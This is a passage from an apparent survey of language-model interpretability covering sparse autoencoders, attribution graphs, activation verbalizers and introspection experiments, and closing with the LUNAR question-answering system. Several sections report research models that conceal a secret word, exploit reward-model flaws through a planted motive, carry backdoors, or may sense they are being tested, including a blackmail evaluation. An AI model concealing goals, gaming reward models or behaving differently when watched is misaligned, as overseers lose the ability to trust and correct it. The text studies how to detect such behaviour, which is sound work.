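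The latent for Arabic script had similar gaps. It was inactive in five examples of the prefix "al-", where another latent for Arabic was active instead. Missed cases are harder to find than false alarms, because a researcher has to search texts that did not activate the latent. Templeton and colleagues could check that the Golden Gate Bridge was present when its latent was active, but they found it harder to measure how reliably a latent activates when its subject appears.

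### Other runs and missing features

If latents were the network's own units, training the SAE again should produce the same ones. Bricken and colleagues found encouraging evidence when they trained a second one-layer model from different random weights and fitted a new SAE to it. The activations of the Arabic latents in the two SAEs had a correlation of 0.91, and latents for Hebrew and DNA sequences also had close matches. The researchers had selected all of these latents because they were easy to study.

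Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same language model and data, changing only the random starting weights. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the latents were shared between runs. The others could still describe real patterns, like the neurons that differed between the five GPT-2 models. But a single run cannot give a complete list of features, so the absence of a latent for deception would not show that the model has no such feature.

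The rebuilt activations are also incomplete. When Bricken and colleagues substituted them for the originals in the one-layer model, the prediction error rose 21 per cent as much as it would have if they had removed the MLP's contribution. An SAE with 131,072 latents reduced this figure to 5.5 per cent. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the SAEs left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. Some of this may be noise, but it could also contain features that the SAEs missed.

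Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts needed larger SAEs, but adding latents became less efficient. In the largest SAE, about 65 per cent of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million active ones. The SAE with 4 million latents had about 2.7 million active ones, so eight times as many latents yielded only about four times as many active ones.

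In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial activations with known features to measure how many features an SAE misses. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and level of sparsity. In the more realistic test, where some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43 per cent.

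When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9 per cent of them and the other three found almost none. The method can therefore succeed under favourable conditions, but a good reconstruction does not show that it has found the features. The artificial features were also independent of one another, whereas real features tend to occur in groups, so these percentages may not apply to language models.

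### Good scores from random networks

A network that has learned nothing should score worse on an interpretability test than a trained one. Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model and training a new SAE on it. Many of the SAE's latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could not make sense of most of the others.

In larger models, the usual scores can be similar for trained models and random ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described a sample of latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions. In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores. As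 a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

Random networks can score well because their input already has structure. The word "boat" always starts as the same vector, and after random layers change that vector, it may still be distinguishable from the vectors of other words. An SAE can then find a latent for "boat", and the description "the word boat" will predict its activations accurately. The description is correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned.

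Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random models differed in how many distinct tokens activated each latent. Latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those in random models remained tied to one or a few tokens. An earlier study of networks that process chess games also found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues' results weaken the usual scores as evidence for SAEs, but they don't show that latents from trained networks are meaningless.

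### Random directions in a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite test, using a trained language model but restricting what the SAE could learn. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One restricted version kept every decoder direction at its random starting value. A second, called soft-frozen, let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or above. A third fixed the encoder weights at random values.

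The researchers also tested whether they could use the latents to edit facts, for example by changing the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan while keeping French as its answer for the language Parisians speak.

| SAE | Explained variance | Fact-editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
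| Fixed random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different types of SAE. Descriptions of latents in the soft-frozen version predicted with 88 per cent accuracy whether a text would activate them, compared with 90 per cent for the fully trained version and 50 per cent for guessing. The restricted SAEs also came close to the fully trained ones when a probe had to identify a concept, such as the language of a text, from a single latent. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

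The soft-frozen directions were only partly random, so this version of the SAE could still learn a great deal. A direction of length 1 can have a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting value and 0.6 with another direction that the SAE has learned, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully fixed versions are a cleaner comparison, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

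Even the fully fixed versions could learn something. With fixed decoder directions, the SAE could still learn when to activate each latent, which may be enough for an accurate description. The editing test also trains a filter that selects which latents to change, so some of the success may come from the filter. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs. They think a new design that clearly beat the restricted versions would provide better evidence that it had learned real features.

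### Losses to simple probes

Researchers can test latents on practical tasks without settling which features are real. If latents divide a network's information in a useful way, they should help someone detect a concept, especially when there are few labelled examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or text about a living room.

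The researchers trained probes on up to 128 sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. For comparison, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they then selected the method that did best on validation data and tested it on new examples. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on the new examples was slightly worse than when they chose from only the ordinary classifiers.

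SAE probes also had no consistent advantage when the researchers reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or gave some examples the wrong label. They often did worse than an ordinary probe when the new examples differed from the training data, for instance by being in another language. One reason was that some of the selected latents were irrelevant. The probe for "living room" included a latent for scientific equipment along with one for living rooms. Keeping only the most relevant latent helped, and the latents' descriptions made it possible to identify that one.

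Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, while probes that used a few SAE latents did distinctly worse on the new kinds of request. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. Two researchers worked on both studies, so the results are not fully independent, but the tasks were different.

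### Where SAEs still help

Both studies began with labelled examples, which favours ordinary probes. The strongest argument for SAEs is that they help researchers explore when nobody yet knows what to look for. Engels and colleagues found the circles for days and months by grouping an SAE's latents, and a probe for "Tuesday" would not have revealed the circle of days. Researchers can still draw hypotheses from an incomplete or unstable list of latents and test them by other means.

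Kantamneni and colleagues also cite several successful uses of SAEs. Marks and colleagues used latents to find and remove bias in a classifier. Smith and Brinkmann found undesirable features in a model that had learned to predict human preferences. Karvonen and colleagues found that, when labelled data were scarce, SAEs worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. Each of these studies examined one example in detail, and the quality of the comparisons varied.

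SAEs should also be compared fairly with simpler methods when they are used to explore data. Kantamneni and colleagues initially thought SAEs were useful for finding mislabelled data and misleading patterns in a data set, but simpler methods achieved similar results. An SAE can still be a reasonable place to start, even when a probe is the better final detector.

### From stored features to computation

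An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder, as Shi and colleagues describe it, extends the method to part of a layer's computation. It takes an MLP's input and is trained to predict the MLP's output, again using only a few active latents. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and study the connections between latents.

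The strength of a direct connection is easy to calculate. Suppose a latent adds its value times (−0.6, 0.8) to the residual stream, and a latent in a later layer has encoder weights (−3, 4). Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results gives a connection strength of 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. If the first latent has a value of 0.4, it contributes 0.4 × 5 = 2 to the input of the second.

An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens, the active latents and the possible outputs, and its arrows show how much each node contributes to later ones. To keep the calculation simple, researchers hold the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt. The graph therefore shows which information the attention heads moved between tokens, but not why they moved it. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, the researchers add the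 difference as an unexplained error node that still affects later nodes.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one example, the model had to complete "36+59=" without writing out any working. The graph contained two main routes that ran side by side:

- One route estimated the size of the answer from the approximate sizes of the two numbers, and arrived at roughly 92.
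- The other worked out the last digit. It included a latent that was active when a number ending in 6 was added to one ending in 9, and this led to latents for sums ending in 5.

Later latents combined the two results to get the correct answer, 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. Neither route is enough alone, because the first cannot distinguish 95 from 94 and the second cannot distinguish 95 from 85.

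When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. That method is correct, but it did not appear in the graph of the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and separately learned to produce answers directly.

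The latents for the last digit were also active in texts that contained no written sum. In one, the model had to predict the year of a journal issue, which it could calculate from the volume number and the year the journal began. This is evidence that the latents represent a general step in addition rather than the wording of an arithmetic question.

The graph describes a substitute network, which might reach the same answer as the original model in a different way. In many of their examples, Lindsey and colleagues therefore changed groups of latents in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graphs predicted. By their own judgement, the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even for these prompts, they say, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

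### Splitting the weights

SAEs and transcoders add a new network that can make errors of its own. Parameter decomposition instead splits the original network's weights into components that sum to the originals. The aim is for each input to need only a few components, so that removing the rest leaves the output unchanged.

Suppose a layer doubles its first input and triples its second. Its table of weights has rows (2, 0) and (0, 3). One component, with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), does the doubling, and another, with rows (0, 0) and (0, 3), does the tripling. For the input (1, 0), removing the second component would not change the output. Real weights rarely separate this neatly, so a training procedure has to search for the components.

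Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) developed one such procedure in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. It estimates how much each component matters for a given input, then weakens the less important ones by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. In small artificial networks with known mechanisms, it recovered the expected components. Some of these networks stored more features than they had dimensions, so the method could separate mechanisms that shared neurons. Because the components together make up the network's own weights, they don't leave an unexplained remainder as an SAE does, but they still need descriptions.

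## Translating activations into words

Researchers who find a latent still have to work out what it responds to. A verbalizer is a method or model that tries to skip this step by turning activations directly into words or sentences. Verbalizers differ in how much training they need:

| Method | What researchers train | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | A ranked list of tokens |
| Jacobian lens | Nothing, but they average measurements over 1,000 texts | A ranked list of tokens |
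| Patchscopes | Nothing | Text from the model itself |
| LatentQA and activation oracles | A language model, on questions with known answers | An answer to a question |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two language models, one that describes an activation and one that rebuilds it from the description | Several short passages |

Trained verbalizers can express much more than a list of tokens can, but more of their output may come from their training rather than from the activation.

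### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

The logit lens takes a vector from an earlier layer and applies the model's output matrix, which normally turns the final vector into token scores. This often works in late layers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and a direction can keep its meaning from one layer to the next. In early layers, the model may store the same information along different directions.

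Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" as (1, 0), later layers rotate this a quarter turn to (0, 1), and the output matrix uses the second number as the score for "spider". The logit lens skips those later layers, so it gives the word a score of 0. Applying the rotation first would give it a score of 1.

The Jacobian lens estimates a correction of this kind for each layer. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change to an activation vector would change the last layer's vectors, both at the same token and at later ones. Averaging over many positions and 1,000 texts gives a single matrix, J, for the layer. The readout is then:

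token scores = output matrix × normalised (J × activation vector)

Because of the averaging, the top tokens are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts. An older method, the tuned lens, trains a matrix for each layer to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tended to show the answer early and miss the steps leading to it.

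### From spider to ant

One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and the Jacobian lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. This changed the model's answer to 6.

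They repeated this with 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step. The swap made the expected new answer the most likely output in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out the number. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap worked only because the "spider" direction already contained some of "8".

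The lens can translate only a small part of an activation into words. About 25 token directions were typically active at once, and together they never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions would. But this part strongly affected the model's answers. In one test, the model was told to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping only the readable part of the concept for that of another item put the new item among the five most likely outputs in 59 per cent of trials. An equally large swap of the remainder, which held about 93 per cent of the concept's variance, did so in only 5 per cent.

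A word in the readout can be irrelevant to what the model is doing. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. After the researchers swapped it for "French", the model said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The readout can also omit information that the model is using. When the model was breaking lines at a fixed width, which requires a count of characters, numbers appeared in the readout only if the researchers asked for the count.

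The lens is also limited to concepts that match a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its output is mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

### Outside views of the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the readable representations work like a global workspace, a shared store that many processes in a brain can use. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, wrote the invited commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They mention that the Anthropic report changed while they were writing, partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an independent explainer, points out that the results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

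The Jacobian lens's advantage over the simpler logit lens depends on the layer. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both to look for answers that the model Minerva-7B represented internally but did not give. In the later-middle layers, the Jacobian lens found 25 such cases and the logit lens 21, though we can't tell from the count which lens was right about the other four. For a question about the *Mona Lisa*, the Jacobian lens listed rival painters 16 per cent of the way through the network, where the logit lens showed nothing relevant. From 64 per cent onwards, the two lenses were almost indistinguishable.

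Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, object that the lens lacked a detailed theory of what it measures. In their analysis, the lens averages over the model's likely outputs, and this average consists largely of predictions about the near future and a few concepts. They report that separating these components helps the lens find the correct intermediate concepts.

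### Verbalizers that write sentences

Patchscopes uses the model to explain its own activations. A researcher copies an activation into another prompt, for example in place of a word that the prompt asks the model to describe, and reads what the model writes. This needs no additional training, and the output can be a whole sentence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that models can do this to some extent without training for the task, but that training on examples works substantially better.

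LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Researchers know the correct answers because they set up the conversations that the activations come from. For instance, they might instruct a chatbot to bring up quantum mechanics, record its activations later in the conversation, and ask the model how the chatbot is trying to engage the user.

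In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models of this kind, which they call activation oracles, on a wider range of tasks, including classification and predicting the text around an activation. They tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information, including one that had learned to make the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. An oracle identified both that model's goal and the word. Even narrowly trained oracles often worked on unfamiliar tasks, and adding more kinds of training data consistently improved performance.

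However, a correct answer can be misleading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and answers from that text. For example, if the text describes a man coughing and the oracle answers that he is ill, the oracle may have inferred the illness even if the original model never did.

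An oracle's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording raised or lowered the scores of their own oracles by up to 10 per cent. When they asked one to explain a model's answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, it produced a made-up, unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. They had trained these oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

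### Rebuilding an activation from a description

A natural language autoencoder removes the need for questions. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has to rebuild an activation, but the only thing that passes between its two halves is text:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a token in a fixed prompt, and writes four or five short passages about it.
2. The reconstructor receives only these passages and produces an activation vector.
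3. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a close match with the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the match closer.

Both halves start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer wrote nonsense at first, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both halves on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries and was told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point.

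The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained. If activations have a mean squared distance of 0.5 from their average and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The fraction was 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training.

The descriptions were useful in tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka", the prompt's only obvious hint. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies, and they later found such examples. The method takes a lot of computation, because every activation requires about 500 tokens of output.

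### Plausible or present

The main objection to trained verbalizers is an argument in three steps:

1. A trained verbalizer is itself a large network that nobody can read.
2. Its training rewards correct answers or accurate reconstructions. Text can earn this reward by quoting the input, or by adding guesses that fit the topic, without describing what the model represents.
3. A fluent and plausible description is therefore weak evidence that the activation contains what it describes.

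Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept the second step, writing that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. The conclusion does not rule out other evidence, so researchers have looked for ways to check the descriptions.

### Secrets known to the experimenter

The most direct test is to plant a fact in a model and check whether a verbalizer reveals it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. An AI agent that could talk to the model and read its activations through a natural language autoencoder discovered this motive without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

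The verbalizer uncovered the secret, but it had started as a copy of the model with the secret, so its own weights contained information about the invented study. An activation about adding chocolate to a recipe, one of the model's odd behaviors, might have led the verbalizer to mention the study even if the activation did not represent it. The result shows that the method can uncover a secret, but not whether the secret came from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights.

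*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested other verbalizers on a model with a planted hidden state. The task was to predict from activations whether the model would produce a certain marker. The score is the chance that a random case with the marker is ranked above a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Median score over four benchmarks |
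|---|---|
| Jacobian lens, Anthropic's readout | 0.531 |
| Jacobian lens, larger word list | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle, best question and layer | 0.632 |

The first two rows use the same lens on the same model, so the choice of words explains why one result is close to guessing and the other is moderately good. Researchers who don't know what they are looking for would have trouble choosing the better word list.

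Nobody knows for certain whether an ordinary model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. More than 5 per cent of responses counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 ordinary coding conversations, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model said it was being tested. Even descriptions of tokens next to such a statement did not mention testing.

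### False claims

Researchers can also check what a description claims about the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of these claims were false, and that this share stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about its details. For example, a description for a passage on Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true, so the researchers recommend looking for repeated themes. These error rates may not apply to claims about the model's reasoning, which nobody can check against the text.

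The plausibility of the descriptions may come largely from the initial training on summaries. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* measures this plausibility, and counts a claim that a baking recipe is about dogs, for example, as implausible. Further training reduced plausibility from 21 to 7.6 per cent in an autoencoder that started with plausible descriptions, and raised it only from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent in one that started with implausible descriptions. This may not hold for larger models, and Anthropic's autoencoders did not show the same decline. But the result supports the second step of the argument, because the reward for reconstruction did little to make implausible descriptions plausible.

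### When a false description rebuilds the activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to recreate the activation. Suppose one of 40 activations comes from a recipe for rye bread, and the others come from texts on unrelated subjects such as football and tax law. The false description "a recipe for wheat bread" would still pick out the right activation.

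*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested descriptions of activations from 40 conversations, scoring each by how well the activation could be rebuilt from it. The true description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. The scores also matched a description to its own activation among all 40 in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 2.5 per cent by chance. But the true description outscored fluent alternatives containing one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64 per cent of the time. Readers can therefore use reconstruction to check that a description belongs to an activation, but it is a poor guide to whether each sentence is true.

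A different reward might help. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) replace the single rebuilt activation with a range of activations that would fit the description. Two descriptions can then earn different rewards even if they lead to the same average activation. In three families of open models, this change limited the growth of false claims and bad writing while keeping the benefits of the original training.

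### A reader that sees only the text

A verbalizer's success on a task is no evidence that it reads anything beyond the text if a reader without the activations does equally well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured progress on five tasks with known answers, such as classifying a text, where Opus 4.6's verbalizer improved from 83 to 86 per cent. They acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five. The tasks can therefore show that one verbalizer is better than another, but not that either reads anything beyond the text.

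*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined how much of an autoencoder's reconstruction score could be achieved by quoting the text. One autoencoder received activations from 12 consecutive tokens and had to reconstruct the last activation. It explained about 80 per cent of the variance, but its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens, with no description, explained 64 per cent, so most of the score could be achieved by quoting. The extra activations improved results on one test, identifying the historical period of a text, and caused no clear harm on the others.

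### Changing the words and rebuilding

Researchers can also use a description to steer a model's output. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each of the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house". They report that the steering succeeded only about half the time.

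This change might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided that problem. A user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, even though they had changed only the word for the reward. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, but the behaviour was fragile and did not appear when they tried the prompt through Anthropic's public service. Success also supports only the part of the description that the researchers edited.

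### Injecting a thought

A simpler approach is to ask the model about its own states. Its answer alone proves little, because models learn from many texts in which people describe their thoughts and can imitate those descriptions. For example, Claude said it added 36 and 59 by the method taught in school, but researchers traced a different computation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2025) therefore put known concepts into models and checked whether the models reported them.

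To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before a model replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to the residual stream while it answered. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. If it had mentioned bread first, it could have inferred the injection from its own writing.

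Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models reported no injected thoughts. Some variants that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests often gave false alarms.

The same vectors did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions, which is evidence against the possibility that an injection just makes a model more likely to say yes. The result depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised an injection.

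In another experiment, he made the model reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. If he had injected "bread" into the activations before the reply, the model more often said it had intended the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Its answer therefore depended on an earlier internal state, even when the reason it gave was made up.

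### What the later experiments found

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models and found that they could detect an injection without reliably identifying it. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

Some models detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, a model's answers denied that anyone had injected a concept, while the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its sensitivity from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent and false alarms by only 0.6 per cent. It also raised the information in the model's reports about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected from 0.62 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would require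 about 3.17 bits.

Training has a large effect too. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and models did best when they answered as the assistant they had been trained to be. They conclude that introspection comes mostly from this later training rather than from learning to predict text. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a model trained specifically to detect brief injections reached 85 per cent accuracy with no false alarms, but the experiment did not test whether other forms of introspection also improved.

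### Whether a model has privileged access to itself

According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), some psychologists and philosophers think human introspection is closely related to consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion. For language models, the narrower claim of privileged access is that a model can learn some things about its own states better than an outside observer can. Barez and colleagues list this claim among the core hypotheses of interpretability research.

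The injection experiments support a weak version of this claim. The prompt is the same with and without an injection, so a model that detects injections without false alarms must be using internal information.

A stronger claim is that a model can interpret its own activations better than another reader can with the same activations. Experiments that inject a vector into a model's activations do not test this, because an outside researcher could detect the vector with a simple probe. If the stronger claim is true, a verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model should outperform an equally capable one built from a different model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders seem to work on other versions of the same model, though they did not study this carefully. A verbalizer may therefore not need to come from the exact model it reads, but related versions probably represent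 information in much the same way.

Any such access is also incomplete. A model with a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger (a backdoor) may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model rarely reported an injected concept when they added only the part of its representation outside the directions readable with the Jacobian lens, even at several times the usual strength. If these results hold generally, asking a model about itself would miss most of what its activations contain.

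A wrong report can still reflect a real internal state. Gurnee and colleagues made a model begin its answer by claiming to have detected an injected thought when there was none. Its most likely next word was "elephant", which the Jacobian lens had already listed while the model was processing the question. When they injected "lightning" into the question, the model reported lightning. The "elephant" answer was false as a report of an injection, but it may have accurately named a concept that was already active.

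## Stating a problem in ordinary language

People who use language models mostly ask about their own problems, not about the model's activations. They have to get a request into the machine and then find out what it did with the request. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, call these difficulties the gulf of execution and the gulf of evaluation. The first lies between a person's goal and the commands a system accepts. The second lies between what the system displays and what the person needs to know to judge whether the system has met the goal.

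Suppose someone wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising. If the display shows only the current level, they have to watch it for a while and work out the rate. A display that shows the rate directly narrows the gulf of evaluation because it presents the information in the same terms as the goal.

Designers can narrow the gulf of execution with a language whose terms match the task, so that the machine does more of the translation. Hutchins and colleagues point out that such a language is usually less general. A language for drawing graphs makes graphs easy to draw but may be unable to express anything else. Ordinary language seems to avoid this trade-off because people already use it for every subject.

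Stating a request in ordinary language can also widen the gulf of evaluation, which is the difficulty of telling what the system has done. Someone who drags files to a bin can see which ones disappear, but someone who types "delete the old drafts" has to find out afterwards which files the system counted as old drafts. Hutchins and colleagues describe this kind of interface as an intermediary between the user and a hidden world. They also say that language, unlike pointing, can cover a whole class of objects or a long series of repeated actions in one description.

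### A question about moon rocks

The first language interfaces each handled one narrow subject. BASEBALL (1961) answered questions about a season of American League games, and STUDENT (1964) turned algebra problems written in English into equations. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) describes a more ambitious system, LUNAR, which answered questions about the chemistry of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. Woods recalls in the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Solving the Problem of Meaning* that NASA already had the analyses in an orderly database and wanted geologists around the country to be able to use it. Without LUNAR, the geologists would have had to learn the database's file and field names and know that it listed aluminium as AL2O3.

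One of his examples is "What is the average aluminum concentration in each of the type c rocks?" Type C rocks are breccias, rocks made of cemented fragments. LUNAR handled a question like this in three stages.

First, a parser used a grammar of English to work out how the words fit together. Here "average" applies to "aluminum concentration", and "in each of the type c rocks" describes where to measure it. Rules attached to particular words then turned this structure into a formal query, while a dictionary supplied the database's own terms. Without two conditions that are always true, the query is:

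```
(FOR EVERY X / (SEQ TYPECS) ;
   (FOR THE Y / (AVERAGE Z / (DATALINE X OVERALL AL2O3)) ;
      (PRINTOUT Y)))
```

In English, this means: for every type C rock X, take the average Y of its overall aluminium measurements, and print Y. In the last stage, LUNAR ran the query as a program. Woods gives this as the kind of answer it would print:

| Sample | Average |
|---|---|
| S10018 | 12.48% |
| S10019 | 12.80% |
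| S10021 | 12.82% |

The query specifies only Y, so printing the result literally would have produced a list of percentages without identifying the rocks. LUNAR's print command therefore checked whether a value depended on another variable and, if so, printed that variable too. The user's question had already crossed the gulf of execution, so this addition helped only with evaluation, by making the answer easier to understand.

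The query also shows someone who knows the notation exactly which calculation LUNAR performed. English requests are often ambiguous. In "Give me the average analysis of breccias for all major elements", the phrase "for all major elements" could grammatically modify "give", "analysis" or "breccias". A reader picks "analysis" because people analyse rocks for elements, and LUNAR needed information about the subject matter to make the same choice.

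LUNAR could interpret very little outside such calculations. It treated "What is" as a request to look up or compute a value, so it would answer "What is a sample?" with the name of a sample, such as S10046, and "What is S10046?" with "S10046".

### The trial with geologists

Geologists tried a preliminary version of LUNAR at a conference in 1971. They asked it 111 questions, according to Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI*. Woods reports that LUNAR understood and correctly answered 78 per cent of the questions. Another 12 per cent failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and 10 per cent because of serious problems with parsing or interpretation.

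The geologists were not told how to phrase their questions, which makes the result impressive for its time. But the trial included only questions about the contents of the database, and it excluded comparisons, which LUNAR could not yet handle. Vice adds that the system had much more trouble with questions from non-geologists. Some of its success may therefore have come from the geologists' shared vocabulary and their sense of what such a database would contain.

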